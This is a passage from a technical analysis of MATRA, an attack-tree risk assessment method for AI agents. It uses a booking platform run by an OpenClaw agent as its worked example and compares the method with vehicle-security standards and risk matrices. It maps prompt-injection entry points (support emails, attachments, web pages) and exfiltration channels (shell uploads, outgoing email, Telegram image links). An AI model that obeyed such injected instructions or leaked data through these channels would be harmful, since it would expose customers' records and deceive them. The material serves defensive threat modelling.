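| End users | Confidentiality and integrity | Messages from the agent trick customers into giving up credentials | High | Not rated |

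Each scenario takes the highest rating that any source received. Eight of the nine are therefore High, so the developer cannot use impact alone to decide which to address first. The rule also raises the rating for mistakenly cancelling paid bookings. The matrix rates accidental database corruption Moderate, but the scenario is rated High because a deliberate attack is.

Van hamme and colleagues rate 12 of the 21 combinations of seven assets and three properties, and mark the other nine as not applicable. One of the nine is the confidentiality of the conversation history, although a developer who asks the agent about individual customers will leave those customers' details in that history. The accidental column is also empty for the confidentiality of the database, but an agent that answers support email could send one customer another customer's booking without any attacker.

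Two of the 12 combinations do not lead to a scenario. One is the availability of the agent application, rated Moderate, and the other is the integrity of the workspace files, rated High. Those files include the source code and the scripts that deploy it to the live site. An attacker could get the agent to insert a few lines of code that the developer then publishes, and the altered website could collect customers' passwords for months. This harm seems feasible because the agent can edit files. It could have its own attack tree, and omitting it matters more than a small error in the likelihood of another attack.

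The developer and deployment in this example are modelled, so the ratings presumably reflect the researchers' judgement. In a real assessment, the gaps would be easy to raise with the owner because the matrix shows every dismissed combination.

### Are assets the wrong place to start?

Adam Shostack, whose textbook supplied the earlier advice on attack trees, has long argued against starting with assets. *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?* (Shostack, 2014) repeats the book's claim that there is "no direct line from assets to threats". An analyst who has listed the assets still needs another way to find what could go wrong. In Shostack's view, the list at best helps the analyst know what to look for in a model of the software, so the analyst might as well start with the model.

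His example is a retail bank, where the obvious asset is money. An analyst might start with the general ledger, the only place where money moves between accounts. But nearly everything the bank runs has access to the ledger, from the website that shows balances to the programs that calculate tax. Tracing all that access produces more or less a model of the bank's software, and it costs more than modeling the software directly because the bank has to bring in people who can explain how the business moves money.

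Shostack was replying to a review by Gunnar Peterson, who thinks assets work better than software as a starting point in banks, supply chains and healthcare. Peterson argues that more of the organisation can join a discussion about accounts and confidential data, and that the resulting threats are easier to connect to business losses. Shostack accepts the second point, but says that in his experience assets come up after someone has found a problem in the software. He concludes that the best starting point depends on who is doing the work, and that people who know the software should start with it.

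Shostack complains that a list of assets leads nowhere by itself. The usual reply is that the data flow diagram connects the assets to the threats. An analyst using MATRA finds the assets in the diagram and later returns to it, with the catalogues, to trace the ways of reaching them. This answers the complaint and is close to what Shostack recommends.

The reply is also a large concession, since the developer still finds most threats by using the diagram and the catalogues. Naming a harm narrows down which parts of the booking platform to examine, which is why heavy queries appear only in the tree for an outage. Listing assets doesn't help with this, because one agent can reach nearly every part of the platform, much as the bank's programs can all reach the ledger. The extra work that Shostack describes is small here, because the developer knows both the software and the business. In a large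 company it could be substantial, and a better understanding of the consequences of each failure would have to justify it.

His other criticism is harder to answer. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Assets, Again* distinguishes things the owner wants to protect, things attackers want, and stepping stones. Owners tend to think of the first and can miss the others. The same blog's *The Asset Trap* gives an example from the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian hackers got into the US government's networks. A news report speculated that they had taken nuclear secrets, vaccine data or weapons designs. Shostack's guess was that they most wanted the keys that mail servers use to sign outgoing email, which would let them forge messages from officials that would pass any check. He says he had no evidence for this, but he doubted that many organisations listed these keys as assets.

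A data flow diagram helps with this only if it shows the key. Van hamme and colleagues improve on Shostack's typical list by including credentials, the agent's memory and its settings, which matter mostly for what an attacker could do with them. But each of these is the root of a separate tree, so the connection to the final harm can get lost. The tree for stolen customer records has two objectives, manipulating the agent and getting the data out through it. An attacker who had stolen the database password might need neither. If the database accepts connections from the internet, the attacker could log in directly and copy the records.

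Intel's example of the key and the encrypted file handles this better, because the analyst lists every asset the thief must compromise to reach the goal. An analyst using MATRA can get the same benefit by checking which other assets each credential in the diagram opens, and adding that route to their trees.

### Harms that fit the three properties badly

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are properties of information and the systems that hold it. They fit the database well, but people are harder to describe in these terms. Van hamme and colleagues classify the deception of customers as a loss of both confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality makes sense if a customer gives away a password, but it is less clear what a customer's integrity would be. The deceptive email is also unauthorised, so it could appear in the scenario for the messaging accounts too, where the harm is to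 the developer's reputation and relationships.

Adding more properties does not necessarily help. Mauri and Damiani use six, adding authenticity, authorisation and non-repudiation to the usual three, and define them for machine learning. An output is authentic if the model verifiably produced it. Authorisation means only permitted people can give the model input and receive its output. Non-repudiation means nobody can deny that the model produced an output. Suppose a customer sends a support email containing hidden instructions, and the agent writes to other customers asking for their passwords. The agent did write the messages, the logs record it, and customers are allowed to email support. None of the three added properties has clearly failed, yet the customers have been deceived. The definition of integrity fits better, because an outsider has added to the information the model uses, but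 it describes only how the attack began and leaves out what happened to the customers.

Spoofing, the ordinary STRIDE category for taking on someone else's identity, describes the harm better. The customers trust the attacker's request because it arrives in a message from the booking platform.

Financial loss can be just as hard to classify. Karagjaur lists "denial of wallet" attacks, which run up the owner's bill for using a model, as a threat to availability. But if an attacker gave the booking agent endless work, the developer might owe Anthropic a great deal of money while the website, the database and the agent all stayed online. Money is not among the seven assets either. Privacy raises a similar problem, because an agent might use customers' details for a purpose they never agreed to without revealing them to anyone outside the business. Van hamme and colleagues leave privacy-specific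 threats to other methods.

The three properties are most useful as questions to ask about every asset, and the description of the harm should take precedence over the label. The label matters because Van hamme and colleagues use it to choose the objectives in a tree. A loss of confidentiality requires the attacker to get data out of the system, and a loss of integrity requires an unauthorised action. Suppose the agent sends a customer an email that leads to a fake login page, and the customer types in a password. The password never passes through the agent. An analyst who relied on the confidentiality label would look for a way to get data out of the system, but the attacker only needs the agent to send the email.

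## Building the tree from impact to vector

Once the owner has named a harm, the analyst works down from it to the channels through which it could happen. Van hamme and colleagues give the fullest account of this for the theft of customer details and booking records from the production database. They label the scenario IS6 and assess it with a malicious customer as the threat source. Their trees have four levels:

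- **Impact scenario:** the harm at the root, here customer records leaving the database.
- **Attack objective:** a condition that the attacker must achieve, together with the other objectives beside it, for the harm to occur. The theft has two, which are manipulating the model and getting the data out.
- **Technique:** a general method of achieving an objective, such as indirect prompt injection.
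- **Attack vector:** a technique as an attacker would carry it out through one channel of this system, such as indirect prompt injection through a support email. Vectors are the leaves of the tree.

The step from technique to vector is where a known kind of attack becomes a claim about one deployment.

### Three stages of construction

In the first stage, the analyst splits the impact scenario into objectives. This takes a clear description of the harm but no knowledge of particular attacks. In all of Van hamme and colleagues' adversarial trees, one objective is to manipulate the model's behaviour. The other depends on which property of the asset the attacker compromises:

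| Property | Objective alongside manipulation | Example from the booking platform |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Move data outside the trust boundary | Customer records reach an outsider |
| Integrity | Carry out an unauthorised action | A command alters the bookings |
| Availability | Use up resources | Heavy queries stop the booking site |

In the second stage, the analyst chooses techniques for each objective. Van hamme and colleagues consult catalogues from OWASP, MITRE, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and Cisco alongside the data flow diagram, and keep the techniques most relevant to the system. They also note the controls already in place, which affect the likelihood scores. Most of the evidence at this stage comes from other systems. An analyst can learn from it that some chat applications leak data by loading images, but not whether the application being analysed loads them.

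In the third stage, the analyst looks for every channel in this system through which each technique could work. To find them, the analyst uses a data flow diagram drawn from the owner's architecture documents, source code and deployment settings. For prompt injection, the analyst follows the arrows that carry outside text to the model, and for data theft, those that lead from the agent to places outside the trust boundary. The analyst can check most of these channels directly, for instance by reading the email plugin's code to see what it does with attachments.

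No amount of checking settings will expose a missing objective, however, because that is a mistake in reasoning about the harm.

### Necessary objectives and alternative vectors

The objectives sit under an AND node because the theft requires both. The records stay in the system if the agent cannot send data out, even when the customer manipulates it, and an agent that can send data out goes on answering support email as the developer intended unless someone manipulates it. Techniques and vectors are alternatives, so they sit under OR nodes. A customer whose instructions reach the model through an attachment does not also need a web page, and one upload of the customer table is enough to get the data out.

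An analyst can test an AND node by assuming that every objective under it succeeds and asking whether the harm must follow. The two objectives for the theft pass this test only if the agent can also read the records.

Van hamme and colleagues treat obtaining the records as part of the objective of getting the data out, which they define as transmitting customer records. That is reasonable when the agent already has the database password, but it leaves the tree without a node for the password. An analyst could add "obtain the records" as a third objective. The developer could then see from the tree that removing the agent's access would close every path that depends on it.

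The AND node also covers only thefts that go through the agent. To include a direct login with a stolen database password, the analyst would put an OR node directly under the root. One branch would be the login and the other the theft through the agent, with its objectives still joined by AND.

### The tree for stolen customer records

The study covers two techniques for manipulating the model, direct and indirect prompt injection, and two for getting the data out. In tool-based exfiltration, the agent calls a tool that sends the data. In rendered-markup exfiltration, the data leaves inside a web address in the agent's reply, as with the Telegram image. The table shows a simplified tree with nine channels drawn from the study.

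| Objective | Technique | Channel | Where it operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate the model | Direct prompt injection | Text of a support email | Gateway |
| Manipulate the model | Indirect prompt injection | Attachment to a support email | Gateway |
| Manipulate the model | Indirect prompt injection | Web page the agent visits | Browser, on the gateway's host |
| Manipulate the model | Indirect prompt injection | File in the workspace | Tool engine, inside the optional container |
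| Get the data out | Tool-based exfiltration | Upload by shell command | Tool engine, inside the optional container |
| Get the data out | Tool-based exfiltration | Outgoing email | Gateway |
| Get the data out | Tool-based exfiltration | Request from the browser | Browser, on the gateway's host |
| Get the data out | Rendered-markup exfiltration | Image in a Telegram reply | Telegram app, without a click |
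| Get the data out | Rendered-markup exfiltration | Link in a Telegram reply | Telegram app, after a click |

A malicious customer can use either email channel at any time. The other two routes work only if the agent visits a page the customer controls, perhaps through a link in an email, or if the customer's file ends up in the workspace. The analyst should keep each of these leaves for the malicious customer only if the event it depends on could happen. For an opportunistic outsider, the web page would be the main way in, and the email channels might matter less.

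The last column depends on details that a coarse diagram would omit. OpenClaw's gateway is a process that passes messages between the messaging channels, the language model and the tools. Shell commands and file operations run in a separate tool engine, which the developer can place in a sandbox (here, a container with its own network settings). The messaging tool and the browser run on the gateway's host computer, outside the container.

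Because OpenClaw's parts are drawn separately, the analyst can see that cutting off the container's network access would stop only the shell upload, one of the five ways out. If OpenClaw were drawn as a single circle, the analyst could easily assume that isolating "the agent" would close all five. The container is off in the modelled deployment, so all five are open.

The two Telegram leaves depend on software that the developer did not write. Unlike an image, a link leaks nothing unless the developer clicks on it. Van hamme and colleagues give the two separate leaves and treat the link as less likely to succeed. This suggests that an analyst should split a leaf if some fact or control would affect only part of it. Several ways of hiding text in an attachment, for example, can share a leaf as long as the same controls apply to all of them.

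A channel that crosses a trust boundary is a leaf in this tree only if it also takes the records somewhere the threat source can get them. The model runs on Anthropic's servers, so any customer record that the agent reads into its context leaves the developer's computer. The developer may have good reasons to worry about that, but it does not complete this theft, because the malicious customer cannot read what Anthropic receives.

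### Vectors that belong in other trees

Van hamme and colleagues include a vector only where it could contribute to the harm at the root. This is why the integrity trees omit ways of getting data out, and why only the tree for an outage has expensive database use, which takes three forms:

- a query that pairs every booking with every other
- a scan of a whole table
- many database sessions at once.

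A thief might slow the booking site down while copying the customer table, but the slowness is not part of the theft.

Leaving these vectors out keeps each tree realistic and prevents double counting when the owner adds up exposure across scenarios. If the analyst copied every vector into all nine trees, the total would rise even though the system had not changed.

Some repetition is unavoidable because every adversarial tree includes manipulation of the model. For example, a malicious customer could use the same support email to steal records or to corrupt them. The analyst can build the manipulation branch once and adapt it for each tree and threat source, but has to count the mailbox as one entry point when adding up totals, however many trees it appears in.

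### Counting leaves and paths

The simplified tree has four ways in and five ways out, which makes nine leaves. An attack path needs one of each, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 paths. In general, if the objectives have n₁, n₂, … vectors beneath them, the tree has n₁ + n₂ + … leaves and n₁ × n₂ × … paths. A sixth way out would add one leaf and four paths. Closing one of the existing five would leave 16 paths open.

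Each added objective widens the gap between the number of leaves and the number of paths. If the analyst makes "obtain the records" a third objective with two vectors (a database query and a file of exported records in the workspace), the tree has 11 leaves and up to 40 paths. An analyst can examine 11 leaves one at a time, whereas a list of 40 paths would repeat the same facts about the same channels.

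The product is an upper limit, because some ways in may not work with some ways out. For example, the developer might configure OpenClaw so that it cannot write to Telegram while handling support email. The two email channels could then no longer lead to the two Telegram channels, which would close four of the 20 paths. All nine leaves would remain, since each would still be part of another path. An analyst who only marked leaves as possible or impossible would miss the improvement.

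The number of paths is also a poor guide to likelihood. Five of the 20 paths begin with the attachment, and they are not independent because all five fail if the email plugin discards attachments. Two systems with 20 paths each could also differ greatly in risk if only one required a skilled attacker.

### The tree for an accident

For accidents, Van hamme and colleagues keep the shape of the tree but change the first objective from someone manipulating the model to the model behaving unexpectedly by itself. The second objective stays the same. "Condition" would be more accurate than "objective" here, because nobody is trying to achieve either one.

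Like the theft, the mistaken cancellation of bookings requires two conditions. The model has to write a wrong command, and the command has to change the data. The database rejects a malformed command, and a command that only reads data leaves the bookings as they were.

The technique under the first condition is hallucination, in which a model produces false or mistaken output. Its vectors include a wrong database command, an unintended shell command and a made-up answer to the user. A made-up answer changes no records unless somebody acts on it, so an analyst could reasonably leave it out of the tree for corrupted bookings.

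The two conditions are more closely linked in an accident than in an attack. OpenClaw runs commands without asking anyone, so a wrong command normally takes effect as soon as the model produces it. Van hamme and colleagues therefore see the chance of a hallucination as the main limit on accidental harm. Keeping execution as a separate node is still useful, because a developer could add a control there by requiring human confirmation before each change to the database.

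Multiplying the leaves makes less sense when the harm starts with a model's mistake. It suits attacks because an attacker can choose how to get instructions in and, separately, how to get data out. When a model mistakenly writes a wrong command, that command already determines what happens next, so the analyst would do better to list the plausible mistakes and follow each one to its effect.

The same structure fits an accidental leak, in which the agent emails one customer's booking details to another. The analyst could reuse the email leaf from the theft tree but would have to replace the four ways in.

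### Precedents in vehicle security

Car manufacturers faced a similar problem when they began planning cars that would exchange messages with each other and with roadside equipment. EVITA, a research project that the European Commission co-funded from 2008, brought together companies such as BMW, Bosch and Continental with security researchers to protect the networks inside such cars. Ruddle, Ward and colleagues (2009), in *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios*, set out the project's attack trees, which also have four levels:

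- **Attack goal:** something that would benefit the attacker.
- **Attack objective:** a state of affairs that would achieve the goal and harm someone, such as a driver or a road authority.
- **Attack method:** one or more combinations of attacks that would achieve the objective.
- **Asset attack:** a particular type of attack on a specific asset, such as jamming a car's satellite positioning signal.

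One of their trees covers the emergency call system, which is meant to send a car's recent positions automatically to the emergency services. An attacker could trigger a call without an accident, degrade the service by sending a wrong position, or disable it. Ways to disable it include jamming the signal, overloading the car's communications unit and making the unit call a wrong number. The analyst stops dividing the tree at attacks whose probability of success someone can estimate.

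"Objective" has a different meaning in EVITA. Triggering a false call, degrading the service and disabling it are alternatives, so an attacker needs only one, whereas in MATRA the attacker must achieve every objective. EVITA's analysts also judge an attack's severity at the objective level, because that is where somebody suffers harm. An EVITA objective therefore corresponds most closely to a MATRA impact scenario. An EVITA goal is closer to the threat source's motive, which Van hamme and colleagues consider before they build the tree.

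*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) calls EVITA "attacker-centric" because its analysts begin with motives such as financial gain, a reputation as a hacker or a faster journey through traffic. One tree starts from an attacker who wants green lights along the whole road. An analyst can find many harms this way but may overlook those that would benefit nobody.

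The later international standard for vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434 (*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, 2021), starts from what the attacker could damage. It defines an asset as an object that "has value, or contributes to value". A damage scenario is a bad consequence for a road user that involves the vehicle or one of its functions. A threat scenario is a potential cause of that damage through the compromise of an asset, and an attack path is the set of actions that would bring about the threat scenario.

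Abouelnaga and Jakobs illustrate the sequence with a car's brakes. The asset is the data that travels to the brakes, and the property at stake is its integrity. The damage scenario is a high-speed collision after the car brakes fully without the driver intending it. The threat scenario is that someone sends forged messages to the computer that controls the brakes. The analyst rates how bad the collision would be, identifies the attack paths that could lead to the forged messages, and rates how feasible each path is. The impact and feasibility ratings together determine the risk.

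Abouelnaga and Jakobs explain that the standard lets analysts find attack paths either by working down through an attack tree or by working up from known weaknesses. A team that only works upwards can therefore follow the standard without drawing a tree.

| | EVITA | ISO/SAE 21434 | MATRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Benefit to the attacker | Asset and damage scenario | Asset and impact scenario |
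| Where the analyst rates the harm | Attack objective | Damage scenario | Impact scenario |
| How the analyst finds paths | Attack tree | Attack tree or analysis of weaknesses | Attack tree |
| Level of published techniques | No | No | Yes |
| Includes accidents | No | No, attack paths are deliberate | Yes |

MATRA's order of work is close to that of ISO/SAE 21434, and its layered trees resemble EVITA's. Van hamme and colleagues also combine scores the way EVITA's analysts did before them. Both give a set of alternatives the score of the most likely one, and a set of necessary steps the score of the least likely step.

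None of this shows that MATRA was derived from the vehicle methods. Van hamme and colleagues cite Schneier for attack trees and NIST's SP 800-30 for risk assessment, but neither EVITA nor ISO/SAE 21434. KU Leuven, where several of them work, was one of EVITA's partners, so EVITA may have influenced MATRA indirectly. It is equally possible that both groups started from Schneier's trees and solved a similar problem in similar ways.

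MATRA's main addition is the level of published techniques between the objectives and the leaves. In EVITA's trees, the corresponding level describes how attacks on particular parts of a car combine. Van hamme and colleagues instead use this level to record the catalogued attack that each leaf is an instance of. If researchers publish a new way of getting data out of an agent, the analyst can add it under the relevant objective and then look for channels in the booking platform that would allow it.

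Trees for accidental harm have precedent. Ruddle and colleagues note that attack trees are related to fault trees, which engineers use to find safety hazards, and carmakers have a separate standard for safety. Van hamme and colleagues put attacks and accidents in the same framework. A shared framework suits an agent because a manipulated model and a mistaken one can run the same harmful command with the same permissions.

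The vehicle methods are more expressive in some respects. Analysts using ISO/SAE 21434 rate each damage scenario separately for safety, financial, operational and privacy consequences, so they can record an enormous bill as a financial loss. MATRA has a single grade for business impact, and the analyst has to reach that harm through confidentiality, integrity or availability.

EVITA also allows AND nodes among the asset attacks at the bottom of the tree. MATRA has only alternatives below its objectives, which is a limitation for attacks that take several steps. Memory poisoning, for example, needs both a planted instruction and a later task that recalls it, and different controls could stop each step. An analyst using MATRA would have to describe both steps as one vector or add an AND node beneath the objective.

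## Likelihood and risk

Each vector in a finished tree is a channel an attacker could use, but the analyst still has to judge how likely it is to work. In what Van hamme and colleagues call a semi-quantitative approach, experts rate each vector Low, Moderate or High, and fixed rules turn those ratings into one likelihood for the whole scenario. The analyst combines that likelihood with the owner's impact rating to get a risk score from 1 to 9.

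### Rating a vector

The analyst gives each vector two ratings. Capability fit compares the threat source's skill with the skill the vector requires. The analyst has already dropped sources that lack a motive or a way in, so the remaining sources differ mainly in skill. The table gives the fit for each combination.

| Attacker's capability | Low skill required | Moderate skill required | High skill required |
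|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

Residual success likelihood is the chance that the vector succeeds against the controls already in place. It is High when no control applies, and effective controls lower it. The combination matrix turns the two ratings into a likelihood for the vector.

| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
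|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

The matrix is symmetrical, so it rates likelihood as Moderate both for a skilled attacker facing a strong control and for an unskilled attacker facing no control. If the fit is High, the likelihood is at least Moderate, however good the control. This minimum makes sense for a filter that sometimes fails, but not for a password that the agent no longer has. The scale has no grade for "impossible", so the analyst has to remove a closed vector from the scoring instead of rating it Low.

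### The score for stolen customer records

The malicious customer has Low capability, but hiding instructions in a support email takes little skill, so the capability fit is High. No control keeps the email away from the model, because the agent's job is to read support email. The residual likelihood is therefore High, and so is the likelihood of the vector.

The exits seem to require moderate skill, which gives this customer a Moderate fit. Van hamme and colleagues report that the main exits are High by default and that further controls bring every exit down to Low. Under the combination matrix, only a Moderate fit is consistent with both results, because a vector with a High fit could not fall to Low and one with a Low fit could not start at High. The table shows the ratings for the main vectors, assuming a Moderate fit.

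| Objective | Vector | Capability fit | Residual likelihood | Vector likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate the model | Support email or attachment | High | High | High |
| Get the data out | Upload by shell command | Moderate | High | High |
| Get the data out | Outgoing email | Moderate | High | High |
| Get the data out | Image in a Telegram reply | Moderate | High | High |
| Get the data out | Link in a Telegram reply | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

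The analyst then takes the highest likelihood within each objective, assuming that an attacker will choose the easiest route. Both objectives are rated High. The theft fails if either objective fails, so the analyst gives it the lower of the two ratings, which is also High.

The last step combines likelihood with impact. The grades count as 1, 2 and 3, and the analyst multiplies them.

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
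|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 (Moderate) | 6 (High) | 9 (Very High) |
| Moderate | 2 (Low) | 4 (Moderate) | 6 (High) |
| Low | 1 (Very Low) | 2 (Low) | 3 (Moderate) |

Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact High because a leak of personal data has regulatory consequences. The theft therefore scores 9, the maximum.

This is the easiest-path risk, and it depends on very few of the ratings. The analyst could be wrong about two of the three High exits and the score would still be 9. That makes the score robust to mistakes, but it also means a system with one open exit scores the same as a system with five. Van hamme and colleagues recommend also looking at the full attack surface, the total exposure across all feasible vectors. They give no formula for it, so the analyst has to judge how much the extra exits matter.

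A scenario with High impact can only score 3, 6 or 9. Eight of the nine scenarios for the booking platform have High impact, so the developer has only three possible scores to rank them.

### The rule for accidents

An accident has no attacker whose skill the analyst could rate, so Van hamme and colleagues replace capability fit with inherent likelihood, the chance that the event happens without anyone trying to cause it. For example, the agent might cancel paid bookings by mistake because it hallucinates a database command. They rate the inherent likelihood of that hallucinated command as Moderate.

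The hallucination has a Moderate inherent likelihood, and its residual likelihood is High because no control makes it less likely. The combination matrix would normally turn these two ratings into High, but for accidents the result cannot exceed the inherent likelihood, so it stays at Moderate. The cap makes sense because a lack of controls cannot make the model err more often than it already does. The likelihood of the other condition, that the command changes the data, is High because the agent can write to the database freely. The scenario takes the lower of the two likelihoods, Moderate, and with High impact it scores 6.

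The cap does not determine the rating when a control is strong. In the paper's results, a read-only database account lowers the second condition from High to Low, whereas the combination matrix would give Moderate. Taking the lower of the inherent and residual ratings reproduces both results. The paper's general description applies the combination matrix to all vectors, including accidental ones, so an analyst who followed it would score the mistaken cancellation 9 instead of 6.

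The accident's score of 6 may be too high, because the scenario's High impact rating is based on deliberate attacks. With the Moderate rating for accidental corruption, the accident would score 2 × 2 = 4. An analyst comparing an accident with a theft should use the impact rating that matches the source of each.

### Errors in both directions

The rules for combining vectors work on grades but are easier to test with probabilities. Suppose the agent has three exits, each working with probability 0.5, independently of the others. All three fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so at least one works with probability 0.875. Taking the highest of the three probabilities instead gives 0.5.

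That 0.5 would be correct if the attacker could try only one exit. An attacker who controls an agent can usually try several, because a single injected email can tell the agent to try the shell, then email, then an image.

Taking the lowest probability across objectives, by contrast, overestimates the chance that all of them succeed. If the customer has to manipulate the model and get the data out, and each works independently with probability 0.5, both work with probability 0.25, but taking the lowest still gives 0.5.

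These are cases of two general limits. For vectors with probabilities p₁, p₂, … under one objective, the chance that any of them works satisfies

max pᵢ ≤ P(any) ≤ min(1, Σpᵢ).

For n objectives with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, the chance that the attacker achieves all of them satisfies

max(0, Σqⱼ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min qⱼ.

MATRA uses the bottom of the first range and the top of the second, so its combined figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true probability. The table shows how far this figure can be from the true probability when each vector succeeds independently with probability 0.5.

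| Shape of the tree | MATRA's rule | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| One objective with three vectors | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Two objectives with one vector each | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two objectives with two vectors each | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Two objectives with three vectors each | 0.5 | 0.77 |

The rule tends to understate risk when each objective has many vectors, and to overstate it when many objectives have few vectors each. For a tree with four ways in and five ways out, like the simplified tree for the theft, the true probability would be about 0.91. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, but they do not mention that it can also overestimate risk.

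Real vectors are seldom independent, which changes the size of both errors. All four ways into the booking agent rely on fooling the same model, so if it ignores instructions in an email, it may well ignore them in an attachment too. If three vectors always worked or failed together, the chance that any worked would be 0.5, as the rule gives. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026), which presents another scoring method for agents, treats several of its terms as independent and leaves their correlations to future work.

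For objectives, the analyst can avoid the assumption of independence by asking a different question. Instead of the chance that data gets out in general, the analyst estimates the chance that it gets out once the attacker has manipulated the model. The probability of the theft is then

P(manipulation) × P(data out, given manipulation).

The chain rule of probability holds whether or not events are independent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses it for attacks that proceed in phases, multiplying the chance that each phase succeeds given that the earlier ones did.

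*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same idea to the tactics in ATT&CK and conditions each step only on the one before. This is enough because every step is necessary, so an attacker who has completed the third step must have completed the first two. However, the resulting model cannot be used to answer other questions, such as how success at one step changes the odds at another.

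Taking the lowest probability is nearly right when the other objective is almost certain to be achieved. In the default booking deployment, a manipulated agent has several open exits, so the data will almost certainly get out. If manipulation has a probability of 0.5 and the exit has a probability of 0.95 given manipulation, the chain rule gives 0.475, close to the lowest value of 0.5. The overestimate grows when both objectives are uncertain, for example because the developer has restricted the exits without closing them.

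### Repeated attempts

A likelihood means little without a number of attempts or a period of time, and MATRA's grades have neither. One analyst might take "Low" to describe the chance that a single email works, and another might take it to describe the chance of a theft within a year.

Suppose each malicious email has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 50 emails works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Fourteen emails are enough to make success more likely than not. Sending them costs the customer almost nothing, and the developer may never see them if the agent handles the mailbox.

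The result again depends on why the success rate is 5%. A language model's output varies from run to run, so every email might have a one in 20 chance of working. Alternatively, one wording in 20 might always work while the rest never do. Sending the same email 50 times would then leave the chance of success at 5%, so the attacker would do better to vary the wording. The agent's replies may show the attacker which wordings came close. But a developer who notices the first strange email can end the attempts by blocking the sender.

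An analyst can deal with most of this by stating the period in the definition of each grade and estimating how many attempts the threat source could make within it. A malicious customer might make many attempts, while an opportunistic outsider whose web page the agent visits once might get only one.

### From the leaves to the root

MATRA scores likelihoods from the leaves up to the root, as Schneier did with costs in his attack tree for a safe. Schneier took the lowest cost at an OR node and the sum at an AND node, while MATRA takes the highest likelihood at an OR node and the lowest at an AND node. *ThreatForest* (2026) uses software to do the same with probabilities.

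The answer should not depend on how the analyst happened to draw the tree. Take a theft that needs one way in, a, and either of two exits, b and c. The analyst could draw it as an AND node joining the way in to a choice of exits. The same theft could also be an OR node with two complete paths, each of which includes the way in. The two drawings always give the same value only if the AND operation distributes over the OR operation, as multiplication distributes over addition. Costs pass this test:

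a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c).

So do MATRA's likelihoods:

min(a, max(b, c)) = max(min(a, b), min(a, c)).

The second equation means the analyst can score the theft one objective at a time and get the same result as scoring each of the 20 paths by its weakest vector and choosing the best. The result can therefore fairly be called the easiest path.

The usual formulas for independent probabilities fail the test because they give different results for the two drawings. If a, b and c are all 0.5, the first drawing gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. In the second, each path has a probability of 0.25, and combining the two gives 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44. The first answer is right. The second is too high because it counts the way in as two separate events, although a filter that stops the email would stop both paths. The error grows with the number of paths. If every leaf in the simplified theft tree has a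 probability of 0.5, treating the 20 paths as independent gives 99.7% instead of 91%.

An analyst can often avoid this by drawing each leaf once, but sometimes the same fact belongs under two nodes. Suppose the email plugin is the only way into the agent and the only way out, and has a 0.5 chance of being connected on a given day. If everything else is certain to work, the theft succeeds with probability 0.5. A bottom-up calculation multiplies 0.5 for the way in by 0.5 for the way out and gets 0.25. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) explains that the calculation at each node uses only what is beneath that node, so it cannot detect that another branch contains the same leaf.

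The analyst can correct the error by calculating the tree twice, once with the plugin connected and once without, and weighting each result by the probability of that case. Each additional shared fact doubles the number of calculations. The 2021 paper proves that even finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared leaves is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) extends the result to a broad family of attributes. The difficulty is mostly theoretical for the booking platform, because a computer can check all 2⁹ = 512 combinations of its nine leaves working or not working.

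MATRA's rule avoids the problem because the lowest of 0.5 and 0.5 is 0.5, no matter how often the leaf appears. An analyst who replaces the grades with probabilities has to keep track of shared leaves.

Uncertain values make attack trees harder to analyze. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) represents the values of leaves as fuzzy numbers, which are roughly ranges in which some values are more plausible than others. When costs are exact, researchers can handle shared leaves by converting the tree into a chart of yes-or-no questions and finding the cheapest route through it. That method fails with fuzzy numbers because adding two of them treats them as independent, even when both represent the same uncertain cost.

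### The case against risk matrices

A table that turns likelihood and impact into a score is called a risk matrix, and is common in business and engineering. Tony Cox criticised these tables in a 2008 article, "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?". According to Julian Talbot's 2018 summary of the argument, a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox concluded that an organisation cannot use the categories to allocate resources effectively.

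MATRA's matrix can misrank risks in the same way. Suppose the developer defines a Moderate likelihood as 33% to 67% and a Moderate impact as a loss of $33,000 to $67,000. One scenario has a 65% chance of costing $65,000. Both grades are Moderate, so it scores 4, and its expected loss is $42,250. Another has a 35% chance of costing $70,000. Its likelihood is Moderate and its impact is High, so it scores 6, although its expected loss is $24,500. A developer who followed the scores would deal with the smaller risk first.

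*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a matrix in an American military safety standard that reverses the ranking of two environmental hazards. Such reversals do the most damage when likely harms tend to be mild and severe harms tend to be rare. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that a random ranking can be better than the matrix in this situation, and that such mixtures of risks are quite common. An AI agent could easily combine frequent small errors in its replies with an occasional serious theft.

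Multiplying grades is also a problem because the numbers 1, 2 and 3 show only the order of the grades. High impact is not defined as three times as bad as Low, so a score of 6 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 3.

Van hamme and colleagues accept that their ratings are subjective, but defend them on the grounds that the scales are deliberately coarse and anyone can audit the rating at each node. An owner who doubts the 9 for stolen records can work down the tree, find that the image in the Telegram reply has a High residual likelihood, and test whether the app really loads images without a click. If an expert had just given a 62% chance of theft, the owner would have nothing comparable to check.

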